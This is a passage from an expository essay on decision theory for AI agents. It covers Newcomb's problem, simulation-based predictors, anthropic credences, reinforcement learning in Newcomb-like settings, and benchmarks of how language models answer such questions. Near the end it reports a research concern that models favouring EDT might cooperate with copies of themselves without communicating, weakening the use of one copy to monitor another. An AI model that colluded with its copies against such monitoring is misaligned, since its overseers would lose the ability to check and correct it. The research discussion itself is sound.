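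Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and π with subscripts *D* and *a* stands for being that kind of agent. The policy node represents the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent this is its original source code, which may be a computer file or a sketch on a napkin, as long as it led causally to the machine that runs it.

Barnett gives this definition to keep the node from being placed ever earlier in time. In a deterministic universe, one could work out every later policy from the initial state, but that state doesn't implement any of them. The agent's control likewise extends back to its original code but not to the researcher who wrote it, so Barnett's theory also has a cutoff.

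In a prisoner's dilemma between two machines running the same algorithm, the better policy depends on whether the machines share a policy node. Suppose a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build a machine that runs it. The whiteboard is the policy node for both machines, so cooperating is the better policy. Now suppose the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently produce the same algorithm. Each student's design is then a separate node, and each machine does better by defecting. Barnett assumes that the students follow instructions without fail.

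Policy-based CDT can also disagree with a designer who follows CDT. Suppose she copies her agent's algorithm from an article published last year, and a predictor made its forecast after reading the article. The article is the earliest implementation of the algorithm, so policy-based CDT recommends one-boxing. But the designer can't change the article, so by CDT's standard she should add an exception that makes the agent two-box with this predictor and collect the extra $1,000. Adding the exception moves the policy node from the article to her new code, because the article no longer contains her agent's full procedure.

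Barnett argues that a follower of policy-based CDT would refuse to pay in retro blackmail, because it takes itself to be choosing its original code, which the researcher has read. This is right if the original code already followed that theory, as Barnett stipulates, but it doesn't help an agent that started out with CDT.

Placing the decision early also affects how the agent treats what it learns later. Barnett considers a benefactor who tosses a fair coin and asks for $5 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he pays $1,000,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid on tails. Under both CDT and EDT, an agent who sees tails should keep the $5. Under policy-based CDT, the agent should pay, because the policy came before the toss and is worth $499,997.50 on average. If the benefactor instead tossed the coin until it landed tails, the agent should refuse under policy-based CDT, because a policy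 of paying would only lose money. Barnett thinks policy-based CDT is probably equivalent to Spohn's theory, but finds it unclear how Spohn would treat cases like this one.

The definition also doesn't always settle what belongs to the policy. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion helps determine whether the agent smokes. If the lesion counted as part of the agent's policy, the agent would wrongly treat the cancer as under its control and give up smoking. Barnett says that the lesion is intuitively an influence on the policy rather than part of it, but admits that the general line between the two looks worryingly arbitrary. The line is easier to draw for software in most cases, because the code is separate from whatever influenced the person who wrote it.

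### A link that is not causal

Poellinger's *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013) responds to Spohn and also reaches one-boxing, but does so by adding non-causal links, called epistemic contours, to causal graphs. Such a link joins two variables when the value of each determines the value of the other, as a temperature in Celsius determines the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The link has no direction, so changing either variable changes the other. If it joins the choice to the forecast, then choosing one box goes with a full box, and no causal arrow has to run backwards in time. Poellinger considers this more intuitive than Spohn's model and closer to Nozick's story.

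A link without direction would also join the act to a forecast from Monday just as it would to one from Wednesday, so a designer who used it would program the agent to one-box in both cases. But she would no longer be ranking programs by their effects. To keep his models consistent, Poellinger allows the modeller to disconnect other causes of the linked variables during an intervention. Here that would mean disconnecting the forecast from the examination that produced it, which a causal decision theorist has no reason to do when the examination is already over. The links are also deterministic, which suits a perfect predictor better than one that is right 99% of the time.

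### Whether a bound agent decides anything

Schwarz accepts that it can be rational to bind oneself to one-box, but denies that an agent at the boxes can rationally decide to one-box. On his view, binding turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without considering its information and goals at the time.

Spohn can accept most of this. His model contains one decision, made before the forecast, and he says the agent just acts on it when the time comes. The disagreement is over whether CDT "recommends one-boxing" if it recommends only the earlier decision. The answer makes little difference for a programmed agent, because the designer chose on Tuesday, the machine takes one box on Thursday, and the money is the same whether or not the machine's act counts as a decision.

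The machine does not have to act blindly either. Son-of-CDT uses its information and goals when it meets the boxes, but it ranks policies as judged from when it was installed, instead of ranking acts by their effects. Schwarz anticipates this kind of move, noting that people who accept blind one-boxing may go on to say that agents should deliberately choose whatever successful agents are disposed to choose. He traces functional decision theory and similar proposals to this idea.

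He also reads Spohn as advising everyone to bind themselves before they know whether they will ever meet a predictor, and attacks that proposal with Newcomb's Revenge.

### Whether anyone can commit in advance

It is more doubtful that people can commit themselves in advance in Newcomb's problem than in the toxin puzzle. The agent in the toxin puzzle knows in the evening what it is supposed to commit itself to, but a person who has never heard of Newcomb's problem has had no occasion to resolve what to do in it. One of Spohn's online critics adds that if an agent can't commit itself, rationality can't require it to.

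Another participant in the discussion replied that choosing a decision theory is itself a commitment made in advance. This seems right for a program, because a general rule covers problems that its author never considered. It is less convincing for a person, who can adopt a theory and then abandon it when facing the boxes.

A program that can rewrite itself may also abandon its rule, unless its designer protects the rule the way she would protect a stored decision to drink the toxin.

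### Whether this is still causal decision theory

One commenter on *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* hoped that Spohn had not simply changed CDT and kept the name. Eight pages into Spohn's paper, the commenter thought it was leading to something that could reasonably be called a version of CDT. The case for calling it CDT is that every arrow in the full graph is causal and the agent ranks decisions by their effects.

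A critic can object that Spohn has changed CDT in the simplified graph from which the agent chooses its act. Spohn defines his kind of CDT by two principles: a decision model contains no probabilities for the agent's own acts, and acts in the model have no causes. The simplified graph satisfies both. But CDT has usually also required an act to be probabilistically independent of whatever it doesn't cause, and in this graph the forecast depends on the act, although only a shadow arrow connects them.

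Barnett's thesis likewise presents policy-based CDT, which gives much the same advice as Spohn's theory, as a modification of CDT. It holds that CDT identifies the right kind of dependence but gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. A designer doesn't need either modification to justify writing a one-boxing program before the predictor reads it, because Lewis's formula already recommends doing so.

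## A predictor that runs a simulation of the agent

A predictor that has an agent's program can forecast its choice by running the program. It presents the program with two simulated boxes and fills the real box only if the program takes one box. If the simulation is convincing, an agent that sees two boxes can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. A CDT agent then has a reason to take one box even at the last moment, without having bound itself or made the early decision that Spohn's argument requires.

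*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, describes a predictor that scans the agent, runs a copy of it through a fake version of the problem, and bases its forecast on the copy's choice. The original faces the boxes only afterwards. The copy's choice influences the forecast without anything acting backwards in time, and the original's choice influences only what the original takes away.

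Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the copy, and suppose that it wants the original to have as much money as possible, whichever of the two it is. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the original, two-boxing brings in an extra $1,000. Leaving out the sums that don't depend on the agent's act, the two options are worth

$$EU(\text{one-box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,s$$

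$$EU(\text{two-box}) = 1{,}000\,(1-s)$$

If the agent's credence *s* that it is the simulation is one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $500. One-boxing is better whenever *s* is above about 0.1%.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published this argument in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Radford Neal made the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He had written a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Neal also answers the argument that a friend who can see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes. He replies that if the agent is the copy, the friend may not be there, and the predictor has not yet decided what to put in the real box.

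Some readers of the LessWrong post objected that CDT cannot let a choice affect an earlier prediction. Neal replied that the original and the copy can be treated as two people who make two decisions. The agent doesn't know which of them it is, much as someone might know they descend from a famous person but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

The same reasoning works when both boxes are transparent. The predictor needs to know whether the agent would one-box on seeing the second box full, so it simulates the agent seeing a full box. An agent that sees a full box might therefore be in the simulation, so it one-boxes. If it sees an empty box, it knows that it is the original, so it takes both. A CDT agent would otherwise have had to install this policy beforehand.

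### A simulation that finishes before the installation

Suppose again that an agent can rewrite itself at 7am and faces a predictor that scanned it at 6am. On the ordinary analysis, the agent installs two-boxing because nothing it writes can affect the forecast. But now suppose the predictor starts the scanned program at 6.10 and runs it at high speed through a simulated morning. The copy rewrites itself at a simulated 7am, its new program faces the boxes at a simulated 9am, and the predictor has its forecast by 6.30.

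An agent that is about to rewrite itself and sees 7am on its clock may therefore be the copy, running at about 6.20 in the real world. If it is, what it writes determines what the simulated program does at the boxes, and so determines the forecast. As before, installing one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 times *s* and installing two-boxing is worth $1,000 times 1 − *s*. The agent installs one-boxing even though the scan came first. It still ranks programs by Lewis's formula, but it now gives some credence to hypotheses in which what it writes causally affects the forecast.

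Retro blackmail changes in the same way if the researcher predicts by running the stolen code. If the agent is the simulated instance, installing refusal stops the researcher from releasing the virus and saves the original at least $100 million. If the agent is the original, refusal costs it at most an extra $50 million. Refusal is therefore better if *s* is above one third.

The simulation must include the deliberation that leads to the installation. Suppose the predictor instead works out from the 6am scan what the agent will write, and runs only the new program, starting at the boxes. No copy deliberates at 7am, so an agent deliberating then knows it is the original and installs two-boxing. It even has a reason to stop its later self from using CDT, since that self would think it might be the copy when it reached the boxes, and would one-box.

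### How likely the agent is to be the copy

It is harder to say what *s* should be when the predictor is less accurate. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. Its predictions are right 75% of the time.

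This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two awakenings. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely the coin is to have landed heads. "Halfers" answer one half, because she knew that she would wake either way. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Here, the agent faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails. A halfer gives a credence of 1/4 to being the copy, and a thirder gives 1/3.

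At the usual stakes, the halfer's and the thirder's credences are both high enough for one-boxing. But if the prize in the opaque box is only $2,500, a policy of one-boxing earns $1,875 on average and a policy of two-boxing earns $1,625. The thirder calculates that one-boxing is better by about $167 and so follows the better policy, while the halfer calculates that two-boxing is better by $125 and so follows the worse one.

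Thirding gives the right answer here when combined with CDT. A policy operates everywhere the agent acts, but a CDT agent counts only the effects of a single act, and thirding compensates by giving more weight to worlds in which the agent acts more often. An EDT agent already treats its act as evidence about what its copies do, so if it is also a thirder, it counts the copies' acts twice. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example with Sleeping Beauty's coin, in which choosing "left" pays 5 on heads and choosing "right" pays 2 at each awakening on tails. Always choosing left is worth 2.5 on average, and always choosing right is worth 2. An EDT thirder values left at 5/3 and right at 8/3, so it chooses right. A CDT thirder also values left at 5/3 but values right at only 4/3, so it chooses left.

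In its general form, thirding makes the agent's credence that it is at a given decision point *x* proportional to the number of times it expects that point to occur:

$$P(x)=\frac{E[\#x]}{\sum_{y}E[\#y]}$$

### Policies that remain stable under CDT

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, proved the theorem on which this approach rests. Their example is an absentminded driver whose home is at the second exit of a highway. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't tell the two exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability *c* at each exit, he expects

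$$4c(1-c)+c^2$$

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected value of 4/3. When the driver reaches an exit, thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that it is the first. If he assumes that he will follow the plan at any other exit, leaving now and continuing both have an expected value of 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that the best plan is always stable in this sense if the agent follows the thirding rule and holds its behaviour at other decision points fixed. They did not think an agent should always hold that behaviour fixed. If the driver instead assumes that he will do the same thing at the other exit as he does now, the only stable plan is to leave with probability 5/9, which is not the best plan.

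Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments* (2016) derives a similar result and applies it to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a copy of the agent. Every policy that an updateless agent would choose is stable under CDT with thirding, but the converse does not hold.

### Forecasts made without a simulation

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the theorem still holds when a predictor doesn't run the agent. They suggest that the agent should perhaps still regard itself as possibly being the prediction. If behavior makes something a copy of the agent, a forecast that always matches the agent's choice might count as one.

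One approach is to pretend that the predictor runs simulations. This works exactly when the probability of each of the predictor's acts can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. For example, suppose that a twin cooperates with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{6}+2p^2-\tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

when the agent cooperates with probability *p* and defects with probability 1 − *p*. In terms of those two probabilities, the same expression has only positive coefficients:

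$$\tfrac{1}{6}(1-p)^3+\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)^2+\tfrac{5}{2}\,p^2(1-p)+\tfrac{5}{6}\,p^3$$

The twin therefore behaves as if she ran the agent three times and followed the majority five times out of six.

A broader rule, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, doesn't mention simulations. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes with probability *p*. The rule assigns the forecast a weight ρ, and it uses a function τ to describe what the agent's act would do to the box if the agent were the forecast. The two must reproduce the effect of a small change in policy, from *p* towards some other *p*′:

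$$F(p+\varepsilon(p'-p)) \approx F(p)+\varepsilon\rho\,[\tau(p')-F(p)]$$

The agent then applies thirding, but multiplies the expected number of forecasts by ρ. For a predictor that is right 75% of the time, *F*(*p*) is 0.25 + 0.5*p*. A weight of 1 fits if one-boxing "as the forecast" fills the box with probability 0.75 and two-boxing fills it with probability 0.25. The agent's credence that it is the forecast is then one half, and one-boxing is better by

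$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000 = 249{,}500$$

Cooper and colleagues prove that if *F* is differentiable, a policy is stable under CDT with these beliefs exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the expected utility calculated beforehand. The best policy according to EDT always meets this condition, so the result also covers a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's genes. A CDT agent choosing a policy at any time after its birth would ordinarily two-box against such a predictor.

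The proof assumes that the agent can randomise and that, once the policies are fixed, each random choice is independent of the others. It doesn't cover predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly as the agent's probabilities change, such as one that fills the box only if the agent is certain to one-box. For some problems with such predictors, the paper shows that the best policy isn't stable under any theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and no credence to being in a situation that could never occur.

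### What the approach costs

The new rule leaves the agent's credence that it is the forecast partly arbitrary. For the 75% predictor, a weight of 2 with a different τ also satisfies the equation, and raises that credence from one half to two thirds. Both weights give the same stable policies. But an ordinary degree of belief should depend on evidence, and no evidence could favour one credence over the other. If the predictor runs a real simulation, the agent is uncertain about a fact, namely whether it is the one being simulated.

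The mathematics also doesn't restrict what kind of thing the agent may identify with. If an agent regarded its policy as evidence about whether it has the smoking lesion, the same equations would let it treat the lesion as a place where it might be, and it would give up smoking. Appealing to shared behaviour helps a little, since a lesion doesn't choose anything, but the equations don't require shared behaviour.

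Another problem is that bad policies can be stable too. Suppose the predictor runs the agent twice and fills the box only if both copies one-box. Always one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and always two-boxing earns $1,000. But suppose the agent expects every other instance of itself to two-box. If it is one of the copies, the box will be empty whatever it does, and if it is the original, two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. It therefore two-boxes, and CDT gives it no reason to stop. This can't happen with a single simulation, because there is no second copy whose choice could make the first one's irrelevant.

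*CDT EDT UDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a version of the driver problem in which the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. Always driving on is best, but always exiting is also stable, because a driver who expects to leave at the second exit does worse by passing the first. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the stable policies are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Finding the best of them is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case.

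### Whether predictors need to simulate

Neal and Aaronson both argue that accurate prediction requires simulation. Neal thinks that anyone who wants the problem taken seriously should at least hint at a method other than simulation that doesn't involve backward causation. Aaronson points out that a person could base the choice on anything, for instance by one-boxing if the name of a childhood camp has an odd number of letters. A predictor of the choice must therefore be able to predict everything else about the person, and Aaronson counts such a predictor as another copy of them.

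Commenters on the blog replied that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may involve only a small part of the brain. One added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew of it and accepted it. Nate Soares similarly argues in *Notes on Can you control the past* that a predictor that can't tell what picture someone will draw may still know whether they will one-box, because it needs to reproduce only the part of them that makes the decision. He thinks reasoning accurately about that part is enough to count as running it.

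The critics seem to be right about programs. A predictor might find a line of code that makes the agent take one box, or prove what a program will do, as FairBot does, without running a simulation that could be unsure whether it is one. A forecast based on population statistics involves even less of the agent's own reasoning. In such cases *s* is close to zero for an agent that takes only real simulations into account, and the cutoff applies again. But a predictor that has a program can usually run it exactly, which nobody can yet do with a person. *When to take one box, when to take two* leaves open whether an AI should make the same choice as a human.

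### Simulations that the agent can recognise

A copy that notices something wrong with its surroundings can work out that it is the copy. If the original can also tell that it is the original, the copy one-boxes, the predictor fills the box, and the original takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. To stay accurate, the predictor has to make the simulation look like the real situation.

A predictor could also show convincing evidence that the agent is not being simulated and never will be. The agent would then have no reason to one-box, and a predictor that had foreseen this by reading the code would leave the box empty. An agent that expected such a predictor to read its code after 7am would still have to modify itself at 7am to one-box.

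Even a trivial difference can matter if the agent's theory of self-location lets it identify only with copies that see exactly what it sees. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. Each twin knows which one it is, so under CDT it again defects, although the colour doesn't affect how either twin reasons. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to identify with things whose observations differ from its own.

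### Whose money the agent wants

The calculation assumed that the copy wants the original to be rich. Neal justifies this by supposing that the copy has sympathy for the original, or that both intended to give the money to charity. But *When to take one box, when to take two* notes that the copy will presumably cease to exist soon after it chooses. If the copy wants money only for itself, it gains nothing from filling the real box. Two-boxing then gains the agent $1,000 if it is the original and loses it nothing if it is the copy. A commenter on *Omega lies*, another online post, observed that an agent would also two-box if it valued payoffs inside the simulation as much as real ones.

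The prisoner's dilemma between a program and its copy shows how much depends on this. Cooperating costs the player 1 and gives the other player 2. If each machine wants points for itself, uncertainty about which machine it is makes no difference, because defecting gains it 1 either way. If both want points for the original, and each gives a credence of one half to being the copy, then cooperating is better by

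$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 0.5$$

A designer can write a goal that doesn't refer to the agent itself. "Increase the balance of this bank account" means the same to the original and the copy, as long as it refers to the real account, whereas "increase my balance" doesn't. The LessWrong post suggests that a designer would want to build in concern for the real counterpart. Participants in online discussions have pointed out that a predictor can get around this by running the agent's decision procedure with a different goal. An agent that knows its own goal can then tell that it isn't the copy, and it two-boxes.

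### What the designer would write

A designer could keep CDT and add thirding and a goal that refers to the real world. Her agent would then one-box against any predictor that ran it in a convincing simulation. But she would also need to stop it from settling on a bad stable policy, as it might with the predictor that runs two copies. The simplest way is to have the agent rank whole policies from the standpoint of its installation, as Son-of-CDT already does. She therefore has no reason to rely on the agent's uncertainty about its location when dealing with predictors that run the program after installation.

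That uncertainty can change what she writes about earlier predictors. Suppose one studied her on Monday, before she wrote the program on Tuesday. By the ordinary calculation, she should add an exception that makes the agent two-box against it. But if she has credence *s* that she is herself a copy in that predictor's simulation, the exception is worth

$$1{,}000\,(1-s)-1{,}000{,}000\,s$$

At a credence of 1%, it loses $9,010, so she leaves it out. She keeps it if she is sure that the predictor only interviewed her and drew conclusions. An agent that rewrites itself will have reason to leave it out more often than a human designer will, because a predictor can run the agent's old code.

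If she also accepts that she might be any forecast of herself, simulated or not, then she might be Monday's forecast too. She would then write a program that one-boxes against both early and late predictors, as an LDT agent does.

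## An agent trained on rewards instead of given a decision rule

Developers now produce much of an AI system's behaviour by reinforcement learning. The agent tries things and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. A designer who accepts CDT can still use Lewis's formula, but she installs a source of reward and a learning algorithm. She then has to work out what decision rule the agent will end up with.

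### An agent and its overseer

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that chooses the act it expects an overseer to score most highly. The overseer may be a person or a piece of software, and it stands for the reward function in reinforcement learning. Oesterheld leaves out the learning process and assumes the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single decision.

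Suppose the overseer scores each act *a* by the utility *U* that she expects it to have achieved, given whatever she has observed, *o*. An overseer who uses EDT gives the score

$$r = E[\,U \mid a, o\,]$$

and one who uses CDT gives the score

$$r = E[\,U \mid do(a), o\,]$$

The agent also needs a theory for choosing the act that will earn the highest score *R*. It can maximise *E*[*R* | *a*], as EDT recommends, or *E*[*R* | *do*(*a*)], as CDT does. Two decision theories therefore influence its behaviour, and they may disagree.

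A causal decision theorist overseeing an agent agrees that, once it has acted, the ordinary conditional expectation is the most accurate estimate of what it achieved, but she denies that anyone should use that expectation to choose acts. An agent that seeks a high score may choose by whatever formula she uses for scoring, so she must either misestimate the results or risk encouraging what she regards as bad reasoning.

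In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time and an overseer counts the agent's money before scoring the agent. Once she knows the amount, she learns nothing more from the agent's act, so the CDT and EDT formulas give the same score. The agent's choice therefore depends on its own decision theory. An EDT agent expects a score of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so it one-boxes. A CDT agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and expects 1,000 more from two-boxing, so it two-boxes.

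Now suppose someone secretly invests the winnings in a cause the overseer values, so she sees only which boxes the agent took. An EDT overseer awards 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. A CDT overseer awards 1,000 more for two-boxing than for one-boxing. With either overseer, the act causes the score, so CDT and EDT agents agree about which act will earn more. The overseer's decision theory therefore determines what the agent does.

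| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer counts the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Two-box | Two-box |
| CDT | EDT | Two-box | One-box |
| EDT | CDT | One-box | Two-box |
| EDT | EDT | One-box | One-box |

Oesterheld proves the general result for these two extremes and notes that real overseers may learn from both the act and the world. A simple mixture shows how the stakes matter. Suppose the overseer counts the money with probability *v*, whatever the agent does. A CDT agent with an EDT overseer then one-boxes if

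$$799{,}000\,(1-v) > 1{,}000\,v$$

which holds unless *v* is at least 99.875%. An EDT agent with a CDT overseer one-boxes if *v* is above 0.125%.

Oesterheld advises that if a designer wants the overseer to settle questions of decision theory, she should score the act before she observes its results. This makes the score less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she will look at both the act and the world, the designer needs to give her and the agent the same decision theory.

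This advice can lead a causal designer to choose an overseer who uses a decision theory she rejects. Suppose her agent follows CDT and will meet a predictor that examines it after installation. She wants the agent to one-box, so she should choose an overseer who scores by EDT without looking in the boxes. If the predictor examined only the designer, before installation, she should choose a CDT overseer. An overseer who sees only the act could handle both cases by scoring it according to the policy that would have been best to install, which is the rule the designer would otherwise write by hand.

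### What trial and error converges to

Most learning algorithms contain no explicit decision theory, so we have to find out how they choose. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran basic reinforcement learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned the acts with the highest expected utility. This is unsurprising if a predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, because one-boxing is then followed by more money on average, and the learner records only what follows each act.

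In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues consider a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not how each random choice will turn out. They think this is more realistic for software, which can act pseudo-randomly even when others can read the probabilities from its code. In their example, a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers start cutting them off.

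In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the agent's situation and its act. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent one holds 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, the same probability with which the agent one-boxes. The average rewards are

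$$q(\text{one-box}) = 10p$$

$$q(\text{two-box}) = 10p + 5$$

$$E[\text{reward of the policy}] = 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner one-boxes 90% of the time, it earns 9 on average when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes. It therefore two-boxes more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. Two-boxing still earns 5 more at every stage, so if the learner keeps trying both acts, the only policy it can settle on is to two-box every time, which earns 5.

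This follows from a general theorem. Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if the act it selects is still the best given that the agent has made that decision. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimates, any policy it converges to must be ratifiable. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because two-boxing pays more given a policy of one-boxing. A learner that stops exploring too early can still get stuck on one-boxing, since it never finds out what two-boxing would pay.

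Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city he expects the traveller to choose. If Death knows the traveller's policy, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated reward can't converge to this policy. In simulations, learners that chose more gradually between acts with similar estimates often did converge, if their preference for the act with the highest estimate strengthened slowly enough.

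That doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, but a gradual learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, where a win scored 1 and a loss scored −10. Learners that nearly always took their highest-rated act switched between the three acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners never settle.

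### Whether training could produce a cutoff

A value-based learner takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor reads its current policy, as a CDT agent that has never rewritten itself would. The designer's choice of learning algorithm affects the prediction, but the learner compares the two acts under a policy the predictor has already read, so the prediction is the same for both.

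Other algorithms compare whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results showing that these learners converge to the policy with the highest expected utility by EDT's standard. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner would earn 10 each time it tried one-boxing and 5 each time it tried two-boxing, so it would settle on one-boxing.

The same learner would two-box if the forecast were fixed before training began, because two-boxing would then always earn 5 more. A learner that met both kinds of predictor and could tell them apart would learn to one-box against those that respond to its current policy and two-box against those that don't. It would then treat the start of training as a cutoff, even though nobody had programmed it to.

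A developer could also train many agents separately and keep the richest. If a predictor had studied each agent before training and correctly foreseen how it would turn out, the one-boxers would have more money, and the developer would keep them. This selection would not produce a cutoff:

| What training compares | Forecast from the current policy | Forecast fixed before training |
|---|---|---|
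| Acts by one agent | Two-box | Two-box |
| Policies tried by one agent | One-box | Two-box |
| Agents trained separately | One-box | One-box |

The rows match the advice of CDT, Son-of-CDT and LDT. But the table applies only if the predictor cannot foresee individual random trials. If an early predictor could forecast every trial, one-boxing would be followed by more money in all three rows, so training would favour it.

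The agent also needs evidence of where each forecast came from. A developer could base some forecasts on a stored copy of the untrained agent and others on the current agent, and label each one accordingly. Without labels, the agent would learn one response to both kinds. Even with them, it might learn a rule that depends on the labels' wording and fails when a predictor is described differently.

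Some evidence suggests that the comparison of acts matters for language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, cites an argument by Alex Mallen that reinforcement learning might push models towards CDT because many reinforcement learning algorithms select acts that cause the policy to receive high reward.

Researchers tested this idea by training Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation gave each copy a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and the other copy lost 1. The researchers graded each response by its average payoff against the other responses in its group and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Defecting raised a response's grade by 1 whatever the others did, so the training favoured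 defection, although a group that always cooperated would have received higher payoffs.

The trained model became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. It also answered that cooperating with a twin is irrational in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training. The researchers designed the training to make such an effect easy to observe, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in commercial training. The result also depended on how they graded responses. If they had paired each response with an identical one, cooperation would have scored 1 and defection 0, and the same algorithm would have favoured cooperation.

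### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

The best language models now understand the standard theories well. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the capability questions in their benchmark DTBench. These 407 multiple-choice questions are about situations in which an agent's behaviour is predicted or the agent encounters copies or near-copies of itself. According to the research group Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40%. Another 130 questions are about what the model itself favours and have no objectively correct answers.

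On the second set, Anthropic found in June 2026 that models with a better understanding of decision theory agreed with EDT more often. Both understanding and agreement rose when the models did more computation before answering. This interests Anthropic partly because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

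A model that agrees with EDT may be following functional decision theory, since the two give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that this theory agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with CDT, and it followed functional decision theory in 10.

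One of those 12 concerned the blackmail letter about a possible scandal. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled their answer, and wrote that this answer was expected. The transcript is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if it really received such a letter.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits the description less well. Cooper looked at 17 questions about choices, rather than arguments, on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and functional decision theory gave the same answer on 13 of them, so in most of these cases the model departed from functional decision theory too.

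Other researchers have had models play games instead of asking for their opinions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but not at all at higher scores.

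The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it could not affect, as CDT does. Others read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating is better above a score of 50% under the first assumption and above 75% under the second. Two models could therefore follow the same decision theory and still act differently at a score of 60%.

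Some of the behaviour is hard to attribute to any decision theory. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated less when the instructions described differences instead of similarities. In a separate online test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem with the ordinary wording, but only one when told to set aside what philosophers think.

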